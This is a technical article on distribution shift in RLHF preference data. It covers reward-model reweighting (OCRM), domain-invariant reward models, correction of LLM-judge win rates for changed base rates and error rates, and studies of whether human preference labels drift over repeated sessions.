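Reweighting also requires the old data to contain the kinds of responses the new policy writes. In theory, any response could appear in the old data, because a language model gives every possible response some probability above zero. In practice, a kind of response that the old policy writes once in a million attempts will more likely than not be missing from a dataset of 280,000 pairs. If it is missing, reweighting can't correct for it, even if the new policy writes it constantly, because there are no comparisons to weight.

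### Results with a model in place of raters

Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM without human raters. They used a larger reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, to label all the comparisons and later to evaluate the finished policies. This is a common, cheap way to study reward models, and it suits a test of covariate shift because the labeling rule stays fixed. But it also narrows the test, because the Skywork model gives each response one score and the higher score always wins, so the preferences contain no cycles or disagreement. Any misspecification has to come from the smaller reward model's limited capacity.

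The main task was again summarizing Reddit posts. The initial policy wrote 278,496 pairs of summaries, and the stand-in labeled them. The researchers trained a reward model on the labeled pairs, then trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Recomputing the weights after every update would have been too slow, so OCRM pauses after every 100,000 training samples to compute weights for the current policy and retrain the reward model on the same old comparisons.

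The table gives the share of prompts on which the stand-in preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's reference summary:

| Summarization policy | DPO | Ordinary PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

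The largest model used GRPO, a variant of PPO, for both the baseline and OCRM. The figures for Pythia 1B are averages over three runs, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 2.9 points, and the others come from single runs. Gains were smaller on a chatbot task with short answers, where three stages of OCRM raised the win rate from 21.3% to 24.5% for Pythia 1B and from 66.1% to 69.5% for Qwen. OCRM increased training time only modestly, from 549 to 653 minutes for Pythia 1B.

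A policy could learn quirks of the Skywork model. In another run, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, both labeled the comparisons and judged the results. The win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages of OCRM. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on using Skywork in place of human raters, although human raters might still respond differently.

### Whether the weights caused the gain

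Because the derived weights vary wildly, Ackermann and colleagues flattened them in the language-model experiments by raising each to the power 0.001. A pair that is a million times likelier under the new policy then gets a weight of about 1.014. They also replaced the old distribution in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new, which caps the ratio at 10 before the flattening. With both adjustments, that pair gets a weight of 1.002, and a pair that is a million times less likely gets 0.986. The reward model was therefore retrained on almost the same data, with almost the same emphasis, as the original.

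Ackermann and colleagues suggest that for their 106-token chatbot responses, the exponent is roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. But a geometric mean over the 212 tokens of a pair would need an exponent of about 0.005, which would give the pair that is a million times more likely a weight of only 1.07.

If the weights caused the gain, stronger weights should change it. The researchers tried four exponents on a variant of Pythia 1B, using two stages of OCRM without the mixture. The win rate was 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, against 64.4% for PPO. It showed no trend over this thirtyfold range, and the differences between exponents are about as large as those between repeated runs.

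OCRM also changes two other things at each stage. It resets the value function, PPO's running estimate of how much reward to expect. It also moves the reference point of the penalty, a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, from the initial model to the policy at the start of the current stage. The researchers tested each change separately with Pythia 1B, using one random seed:

| Training method | Win rate |
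|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and the best result. ProRL, published in the same year, makes the same change under the name "reference resets". The change lets the policy end up further from the initial model. A weaker penalty also allows this, and it improved PPO, but not to the level of OCRM.

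That leaves a gap of 1.1 points at two stages and 4.2 at three. The smaller gap is well within the variation between runs, and the larger one may be real. But retraining could help even with equal weights, because a new reward model may make different mistakes from the one the policy has exploited for 100,000 samples. Running OCRM with every weight set to 1 would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of retraining, but Ackermann and colleagues don't report that experiment.

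They did use raw weights in a toy problem, where the policy picks a point in a square and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. Ordinary PPO stalled, while the reweighted version came close to the best possible policy in three stages. This shows the method can work as derived when the model is badly misspecified and the weights stay manageable. For language models, the evidence supports the staged procedure as a whole but gives little reason to attribute its success to the reweighting.

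Even stronger weights might have little effect by the end of training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training, but the effect fades over repeated passes if the network can fit all its training labels. Once the network classifies every example correctly, weighting some more heavily changes little. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test on a small scale and reached the same conclusion. Reward models may avoid this problem because developers often train them for a single pass over noisy labels. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also cites theoretical work in which the weights still matter when training stops after finitely many steps.

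### Matching the inputs with DIAL

Another way to reuse old labels is to make the reward model insensitive to changes in the inputs. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents a version called DIAL, which trains on labeled comparisons from a source domain and unlabeled texts from a target domain. One part of the network, the critic, estimates how far apart the two domains are in the model's internal representations. The underlying language model learns to shrink that distance while a second part learns the source preferences. If the representations become indistinguishable, whatever separates good responses from bad in the source should also separate them in the target.

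Wu and Choudhury transferred preferences about answers on Reddit from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. With ten labeled examples from a Chinese safety dataset, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. Transfer from fragments of student arguments to whole essays was harder. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58, while a model trained on labeled essays reached 0.86.

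They also applied DIAL to the problem OCRM addresses. After each round of PPO, they treated the new policy's responses as the target domain and adapted the reward model to them. On prompts where the policy had to decide whether to comply or refuse, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also combines old labels with unlabeled new responses, training the reward model to spread its scores for the new responses further apart.

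DIAL's error in the target domain is provably at most its error in the source domain plus a multiple of the distance between the two domains. The proof assumes that both domains share one true reward function. The translation test makes the same assumption, because the Korean, Thai and Chinese versions kept the labels from the English data, so the test would not show whether Korean readers, for example, prefer different answers.

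Matching representations can also fail when the true rule is the same in both domains. In Wu and Choudhury's example, the task is to find the odd one out, which is a vegetable among fruits in the source data and a fruit among vegetables in the target data. The network could match the source's fruits with the target's vegetables, or it could match fruit with fruit and learn to pick whatever isn't a fruit. The second solution gets every source example right and every target example wrong, and the mistake may not show up in unlabeled target data.

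### A bound with a "reward shift" term

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between a policy's measured and true performance, but doesn't propose a correction. One of the bound's three terms is for what the paper calls reward shift, which is the situation in this section, where the reward model was trained on one policy's responses and now scores another's. The term doesn't refer to a change in what people want.

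The term is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the responses it trained on, multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which is the root mean square of the importance weights. The coefficient is 1 when the new and old policies have the same response distribution. It is about 1.7 for the two policies in the cycle example, so if the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on the old responses, its estimate of the new policy's average reward is off by at most 0.17. Unlike the OCRM bound, this one depends on the typical size of the weights, so an extreme weight raises it less if it is rare enough.

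Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. A developer could use these factors to decide whether to collect comparisons on new prompts or on the new policy's responses. The typical error is harder to obtain, because calculating it requires comparing the model's scores with true scores, and pairwise labels give at most the differences between scores.

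The 2026 bound assumes that every response has a fixed true score, which rules out both preference cycles and concept shift. OCRM's derivation assumes less, because it allows cycles as long as the preference probabilities are the same for the old and new data. If the true scores changed between batches, the bound would need another term for the distance between the old and new scores, and adding more old data would not reduce that term.

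## AI-judge win rates: correcting for a changed base rate

OCRM and DIAL both assume covariate shift. Prior shift, in which only the share of each label changes, hardly arises in raw comparisons. It matters, though, when a developer uses an AI judge to estimate how often people would prefer system A's responses to system B's. Here the label is the human preference, the input is the judge's verdict, and the base rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer A. The base rate changes if A improves or is compared with a weaker system. A developer who measured the judge's mistakes on older comparisons then needs to know which of those measurements still hold.

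### From verdicts to a human win rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For two AI systems it uses four probabilities:

- θ is the human win rate, the probability that people prefer A's response. This is the unknown.
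- p is the judge's win rate, the probability that the judge picks A.
- q1 is the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it picks A when people prefer A.
- q0 is the judge's specificity, the probability that it picks B when people prefer B.

The judge can pick A rightly or wrongly. With probability θq1, people prefer A and the judge agrees. With probability (1 − θ)(1 − q0), people prefer B and the judge picks A anyway. The judge's win rate is the sum:

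p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Solving for the human win rate gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The developer gets p by running the judge on all the new comparisons. The other two numbers come from a calibration set, a smaller collection of comparisons with both a judge verdict and a human label.

Lee and colleagues' main example is a judge with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9. It picks A in 90% of the comparisons where people prefer A and in 30% of those where people prefer B. If people prefer A half the time, the judge picks A in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of comparisons. The formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%.

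With this judge, a true rise of 10 points in A's win rate appears as a rise of only 6, because the denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is 0.6. Statisticians call this number Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are independent of human preferences, in which case no formula can recover θ.

### Two ways to read a calibration set

Suppose the calibration set comes from an earlier version of A, which people preferred only 25% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. In 1,000 comparisons from each source, the counts would be:

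| Source and human preference | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration set, people prefer A (250) | 225 | 25 |
| Calibration set, people prefer B (750) | 225 | 525 |
| New comparisons, people prefer A (500) | 450 | 50 |
| New comparisons, people prefer B (500) | 150 | 350 |

The correction uses the proportions of the judge's picks within each row. In both sources, the judge picks A in 90% of the comparisons A wins and B in 70% of those B wins. A prior shift changes how many comparisons fall in each row but not the proportions within it, so the old error rates still apply.

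Reading down the columns gives the wrong win rate here, though it may seem more natural because the developer has a verdict and wants to know the human preference. When the judge picked A in the calibration set, people preferred A in 225 of 450 cases, or 50%. When it picked B, people preferred A in 25 of 550, or 4.5%. The judge picks A in 60% of the new comparisons, so this method puts A's win rate at 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 4.5% ≈ 32%, when the true figure is 50%.

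The column percentages don't apply to the new comparisons because they depend on the base rate. People now prefer A more often, so the judge has more A wins to identify correctly and fewer B wins to mistake for A wins. As a result, people agree with 450 of its 600 verdicts for A, or 75%.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a rule for correcting the columns. The rule multiplies each label's old probability by the ratio of the label's new base rate to its old one, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here it turns 50% into 75%. If the new base rate is unknown, the method starts from the old one, updates the percentages, averages them over the new data to get a better guess, and repeats. In the example, the first pass gives the 32% above, the second gives 37.5%, and further passes approach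 50%.

Saerens and colleagues called the row method standard in 2002. Lipton, Wang and Smola proved in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) that the method's estimates converge on the true base rates even if the classifier is biased, as long as its table of errors can be inverted. With two labels, the table can be inverted if J is not zero. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it suits an AI judge that a developer can query but not inspect.

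Which reading works also depends on how the developer picks the calibration set. A developer who picks comparisons by their human labels, say 100 wins for A and 100 for B, creates a prior shift on purpose, but the rows remain correct. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing the two counts deliberately, because the right balance narrows the final confidence interval.

Choosing calibration examples by the judge's verdict has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer draws the calibration set from the new comparisons but makes 70% of it verdicts for B, to check the judge's rejections of A. The columns still give a win rate of 50%. The rows now give a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 89%, and using them would give a win rate of 80%.

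### Simulated shifts and real preferences

Lee and colleagues simulated five estimators under prior shift, using the same judge. They fixed the true rate at 50% in 1,000 test items and varied it from 25% to 75% in 200 calibration items, with 10,000 repetitions. Only the error-rate correction stayed unbiased throughout. The formulas give these averages at the two extremes:

| Estimate of a true 50% | Calibration set at 25% | Calibration set at 75% |
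|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 60% | 60% |
| Human rate in the calibration set | 25% | 75% |
| Raw rate minus the judge's average error | 40% | 60% |
| Column percentages | 32% | 66% |
| Error-rate correction | 50% | 50% |

The third method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which measures how far the judge's win rate exceeded the human win rate in the calibration set and subtracts the difference. The simulation fixed the judge's error rates, so these results don't show whether real judges' error rates are fixed.

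The researchers also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes for calibration, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models they studied. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

This experiment tested the formula on real preferences but not under prior shift, because a random split gives the calibration and test sets about the same base rate. People preferred GPT-4 in 85% of its comparisons and LLaMA-13B in only 21%, so measuring the judge's error rates on one model and applying them to the other would have been a harder test.

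Correction can also add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. Over 100 random splits, GPT-4.1's raw verdicts put the six models in the same order as the human votes 86 times, but its corrected verdicts did so only 46 times. Correction helped Gemini 3 Flash, raising the count from 0 to 37. With 40% of the votes used for calibration, correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the count from 61 to 75.

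A developer with a budget for human labels could instead spend it on labeling the new comparisons and ignore the judge. In the running example, 200 human labels on new comparisons would give the win rate to within about 7 points. Using 200 labels as a calibration set, with 100 wins for each side, would give it to within about 9 points, even with unlimited judge verdicts. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) proves a similar limit for rankings, where uncertainty from the human comparisons remains no matter how many verdicts the judge adds.

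If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues assessed this way was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark with human preference labels, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for estimating GPT-4's win rate. So for many judges, the advantage of correction is that it can reuse old labels at no cost, which works only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

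### When the judge's error rates change

The rater and the judge read the same two texts and respond separately, so the human preference doesn't cause the judge's verdict the way a disease causes a cough. Lipton and colleagues guarantee stable error rates only if the texts within each label keep the same distribution, which means that A's wins and losses must each resemble its earlier ones. But a win rate usually changes because someone changed a system or the prompts, which also changes the texts.

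The correction also doesn't detect concept shift. Suppose people come to prefer A in 25% of the same comparisons instead of 50%. The texts haven't changed, so a fixed judge still picks A 60% of the time, and the formula with the old error rates still returns 50%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error from using the wrong rates. If Δq1 and Δq0 are the new sensitivity and specificity minus the old ones, the estimate is off by

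[θΔq1 − (1 − θ)Δq0] / J

where J comes from the calibration set. A weak judge has a small J, which magnifies any mismatch.

Suppose a new version of A writes in a style the judge favors. The judge's sensitivity rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and its specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6. If people prefer A half the time, the judge now picks it 67.5% of the time, and the correction using the old sensitivity and specificity gives 62.5%.

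Harder comparisons can cause a different error. If the two systems' responses become closer in quality, as Meta believed happened with its chat models, the judge's sensitivity and specificity might both fall by ten points. A true win rate of 50% would still come out as 50% because the two changes cancel, but a true win rate of 70% would come out as 63%.

Fiedler measured the problem on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, without the final answers, and decided whether it led to the right one. Fiedler calibrated each judge on Qwen's answers and used the same error rates for both models. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

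| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw verdicts | Shared error rates | PPI++, separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In all four cases, correcting the estimate with shared error rates made it worse, and the 95% interval lay entirely below zero. In biology, Mistral Large rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct reasoning but only about 1% of Qwen's. These are judgments of correctness, not preferences, but the same equation applies to win rates.

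*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested the correction on many more systems, though also outside preference data. It compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 software bugs, using automated tests to determine whether each fix worked. The raw verdicts of three judges misestimated the difference between versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the verdicts with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. Part of the increase is sampling noise, which dividing by a small J also magnifies. But the judges' error rates did differ between agents, even on the same task with the same outcome, and the judges accepted more of the failed fixes when the agent was more capable. If that holds for preferences, a judge's error rates would change as models improve.

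The evidence from human preferences is suggestive but limited. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used Chatbot Arena votes to measure GPT-4o-mini's error rates on three pairs of models. Specificity was 0.74 and sensitivity 0.69 when Claude Opus 4 was compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but specificity was only 0.44 and sensitivity 0.70 when it was compared with Qwen3-235B. People preferred Claude to Qwen 45% of the time. If these rates are accurate, the judge would pick Claude over Qwen 62% of the time, and correcting that figure with the error rates from the Gemini comparison would raise it to 84%. But each pair of rates is based on only about 50 human labels, so chance could explain much of the difference.

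### Measuring the errors again

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference between systems and its confidence interval. A clear difference rules out shared error rates, but assuming them can be unsafe even without one. In math, the intervals for the difference included zero and the correction still failed.

Overall accuracy is a poorer check. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested an automatic scorer for unsupported factual claims. Its F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, was 0.92, but its false-positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on the prompt's wording. The reference labels came from another AI model, so human labels might have given different rates.

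Collecting more verdicts won't reveal the problem either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone cannot separate a response's quality from the judge's bias toward certain presentation. In its tests of fifteen judges, cheap models strongly favored longer answers and frontier models did not, so using a better judge may remove one source of changing errors. Other sources may remain, since Li's three judges included GPT-6 Sol.

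If the judge's errors depend on something the developer can record, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's estimate and then combining the results. The same approach could work for easy and hard comparisons. But each group then has fewer human labels, which makes its correction noisier. When Crayton corrected two prompt conditions separately, with 48 labels each, the estimated difference between them was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

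*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts the judge's predicted probability of a human preference across many groups at once, including groups nobody specified in advance. This improved predictions on pairwise preference benchmarks. But the probability of a human label given the judge's output depends on the base rate, so a change in the base rate can make the adjusted predictions wrong again unless the groups capture whatever changed.

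Fiedler prefers to collect human labels for each system and use PPI++, a version of PPI that relies less on the judge when its verdicts are less informative. If the labeled comparisons are a random sample of the new ones, PPI++ does not require stable error rates, and labels from current raters also account for concept shift. In Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena tests, PPI++ produced 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the Rogan-Gladen correction. It did well on Fiedler's math questions but overstated the gap in biology, where the judges were weakest.

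Collecting fresh labels eliminates most of the savings that made the correction attractive. Li also recommends labeling current outputs from both versions on the same tasks. With 80 labeled tasks, Li found that adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%.

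## Kidney-allocation choices: the same people asked again

Meta's ratings could not show whether its raters had changed, because the responses changed at the same time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested for change more directly in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking the same people the same questions again about who should receive a kidney. Their participants compared patients rather than AI responses, but the data also consist of pairs of options, each labelled with the one the person preferred.

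### Holding the questions and the people fixed

In each choice, participants compared two hypothetical patients and decided which should get priority when only one kidney was available. The patients differed on eight features, such as years on the waiting list, years of life gained, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to five sessions. A session took about 22 minutes, and the next one followed 45 hours later on average.

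Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. Two were easy, with seven features favoring one patient and one favoring the other. The two hardest had four features favoring each patient. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' sides of the screen each time to make repeats harder to recognize. Apart from two attention checks, a computer generated the other choices by drawing every feature at random from the same range of values in every session.

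The design rules out covariate shift, because a repeated choice has exactly the same x each time and, for the random choices, P(x) is the same in every session. Comparing people with their own earlier answers also removes changes in who is asked, except those caused by dropout. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and entered the analysis, and only 132 completed all five. Results from the last session therefore describe a smaller and perhaps more diligent group.

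### Why reversals are not enough

On the repeated choices, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Somebody whose preferences never change will also answer inconsistently, so these departures alone don't show that people changed their minds.

Suppose a person has a 90% chance of choosing patient A over patient B each time they are asked. Over many repeats, they will choose B about 10% of the time. This variation is label noise, because the underlying probability stays the same. Concept shift would mean that the probability itself had changed. The Bradley-Terry model allows for label noise, so a developer who fits one already expects some reversals.

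Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals are not just random noise, because they are more common when a person finds the choice difficult, weighs more features or takes longer to decide. These patterns show that the reversals have causes, but not that preferences changed. The Bradley-Terry model predicts more reversals on difficult choices even if nothing changes over time, because choices split more evenly when the two options' scores are close.

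The same link appeared in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study by some of the same researchers. They analyzed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another, over as many as ten sessions. In the larger experiment, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on choices where nearly everyone agreed, and about 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Their answers were least stable when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar priority. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently on different days without changing strategy.

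The timing of the reversals is more informative than their number. Compare two people who each answer the same question twice in each of five sessions:

| Person | Departs from usual answer | Two answers in one session differ | Answers from two sessions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% likely to choose A | 20% | 32% | 32% |
| Chooses A in four sessions, then B in the fifth | 20% | 0% | 40% |

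The first person shows only noise and the second only concept shift, yet both depart from their usual answer equally often. Keswani and colleagues repeated each choice both within and between sessions, so their data could separate noise from concept shift. But they report only the combined rate, so their evidence for lasting change has to come from something other than that rate.

### Comparing one session with another

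The researchers fitted a separate logistic model to the 60 choices each person made in each session, then used that person's models to predict the same 10,000 random choices. They measured how often two models agreed beyond chance. Agreement tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12.

Sixty choices are few for estimating the weights of eight features, so models fitted to different sessions with the same person will disagree somewhat even if the person is consistent. Boerstler and colleagues measured this disagreement by simulating a chooser who always followed a fixed list of rules. Models fitted to the simulated chooser's separate sessions agreed on 88% to 90% of choices. For real people, agreement was 80% to 85%, and they took the difference as evidence that people change how they decide. But noisy answers also make fitted models disagree, and the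 simulated chooser never gave any. A fairer baseline would be a simulated chooser with fixed preferences that changes its answers to repeated questions as often as real people do.

The correlation of −0.12 between agreement and the time separating sessions is some evidence of concept shift, since fitting error and constant noise should both affect sessions two days apart as much as sessions eight days apart. The relationship is weak, though, with time accounting for between 1% and 2% of the variation in the ranks. The correlation also mixes different people, because the longest gaps come mostly from the third of participants who completed all five sessions. If their models agreed less for some other reason, the correlation would be negative even if no one's preferences had changed.

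Keswani and colleagues also split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the agreement between their session models. This gave 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, and two smaller mixed groups. For each person, they trained a small neural network on 80% of the choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Constant noise could explain this whole gap, because no model can be right more than 80% of the time about someone who chooses A with a probability of 80%.

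The best evidence comes from training a network on one session and testing it on the sessions that followed. The network stays fixed and the new choices come from the same distribution, so if a person's preference probabilities also stay fixed, the error rate should be flat, however noisy the person is. For the least stable group, it rose significantly with the number of choices since training in three of the four tests. The table gives approximate error rates calculated from the study's regression, taking its logarithms as natural:

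| Network trained on | Least stable, 10th choice after training | Least stable, end of session 5 | Most stable, 10th choice after training | Most stable, end of session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 27% | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| Session 2 | 27% | 28% | 13% | 16% |
| Session 3 | 26% | 29% | 14% | 15% |
| Session 4 | 25% | 29% | 14% | 14% |

For the least stable group, the networks' error rate was about 27% almost from the start and then rose by between one and four points, so most of their errors were not due to the passage of time. The regression also uses many observations from each person, which makes its results look more certain than they are.

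A rising error rate could also mean that people became careless. If someone with a 90% preference for A starts answering a fifth of the questions at random, the preference probability drops to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. This is concept shift by definition, even though the person's views on kidneys have not changed. In the least stable group, random answers to about one question in six would account for the whole rise from 27% to 31%. But the networks trained on later sessions started out slightly better, and they should have started out worse if carelessness had grown steadily. This is evidence against carelessness, unless the more careless people had dropped out by then.

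The most stable group's choices came to depend on fewer features as the sessions went on, and their most important feature gained weight. Noise at a constant level would not shift their choices in one direction. The group's error rates also rose a little in most tests, so people who rarely reverse themselves can still drift.

For the least stable group, Keswani and colleagues report a steep rise in "model shift", which has a correlation of 0.74 with session number. This result adds little, because model shift is a running total of squared changes in the feature weights, so it can't fall, and fitting error alone would raise it.

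The comparisons between sessions make some concept shift likely, but over a week or so it was small compared with the noise. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods, but their study could not test this.

### Repeated judgments of AI responses

Few studies have asked people to judge the same AI responses twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. When their first preference had been slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases. Noise alone could explain both figures, even if no preferences changed. If the two answers are independent, a person with a constant 80% chance of choosing one response would give the same answer twice 68% of the time, and a person with a constant 71% chance would do so about 17 times in 29.

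*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that many of the ratings developers collect may not express preferences at all. Part of its evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

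Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had given the same response from the same model, to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: a judgment formed on the spot | 14 | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
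| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

The table cannot show how common any of this is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases for being inconsistent. The categories are also interpretations. The researchers assigned them largely by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and they acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference could produce the same scores.

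They describe the scores as coming from different occasions, but PRISM's design makes that doubtful for many of them. After the opening turn of a conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model, so if the model wrote the same text twice, the person saw identical responses side by side. Kirk and colleagues had already examined the opening turns and found a different set of 44 cases where one person scored identical responses. Nearly all of these duplicates had appeared together, and only one person had asked the same thing in two separate conversations. The scores differed by a median of one point and an average of 5.8.

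Two scores given at the same moment can show how precisely people use the slider, and sometimes whether they used it at all, but not a change over time. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. Most of the PRISM cases are therefore better treated as measurement effects than as changes in preference probability. They still matter if a developer turns the scores into comparisons, because an accidental difference between two scores then becomes a preference label. Kirk and colleagues suggest treating differences of less than 5 to 10 points as ties.

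In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words, and found that 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The wording is part of x, so this isn't concept shift either. A person could give each wording the same rating every time they saw it, and the average rating would still change through covariate shift if one wording became more common in the next batch.

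Removing inconsistent raters can change P(y|x) in the training data, just as filtering out disputed comparisons can. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and leaving out the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter might also remove the wrong people. It is based on how much a rater's scores vary across prompts on the same theme, and some of that variation may reflect real differences between the prompts.

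### When a rater's state affects the label

Noise averages out over many labels only if it has no common direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that sustained stress, for instance from reading about violence and self-harm all day, may shift raters' preferences in a common direction, toward responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

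They let the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the rater's state. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in a strained state, and strain raises the probability of preferring the validating response by δ, the average preference probability is

p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the probability without strain. With f at 20% and δ at 15 points, a preference of 50% becomes 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions only measures the 53% more precisely. The reward model then scores the validating response 0.12 higher relative to the other one. That looks negligible, but with β at 0.05, as in most of the OCRM experiments, it would multiply the odds between the two responses by 11 under the optimal policy, which training approaches only part of the way.

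If f is the same in every batch, it causes a constant bias, not a shift. Concept shift occurs when f changes, for example because a vendor moves people from content moderation to preference rating. If f rose from 10% to 30%, the preference probability in the example would increase from 51.5% to 54.5% for the same texts.

These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters, and most of the public evidence of strain they cite concerns content moderation. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing this would require records of who rated what and when, which developers rarely publish. They say the hypothesis would be weaker if preferences were stable over time after accounting for the topic, the model version and the instructions.

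### Which changes a system should follow

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither once a developer has established that a preference probability really changed. They say the answer depends on why it changed. A system should follow changes that come from thinking more about the question and ignore those due to fatigue or wandering attention.

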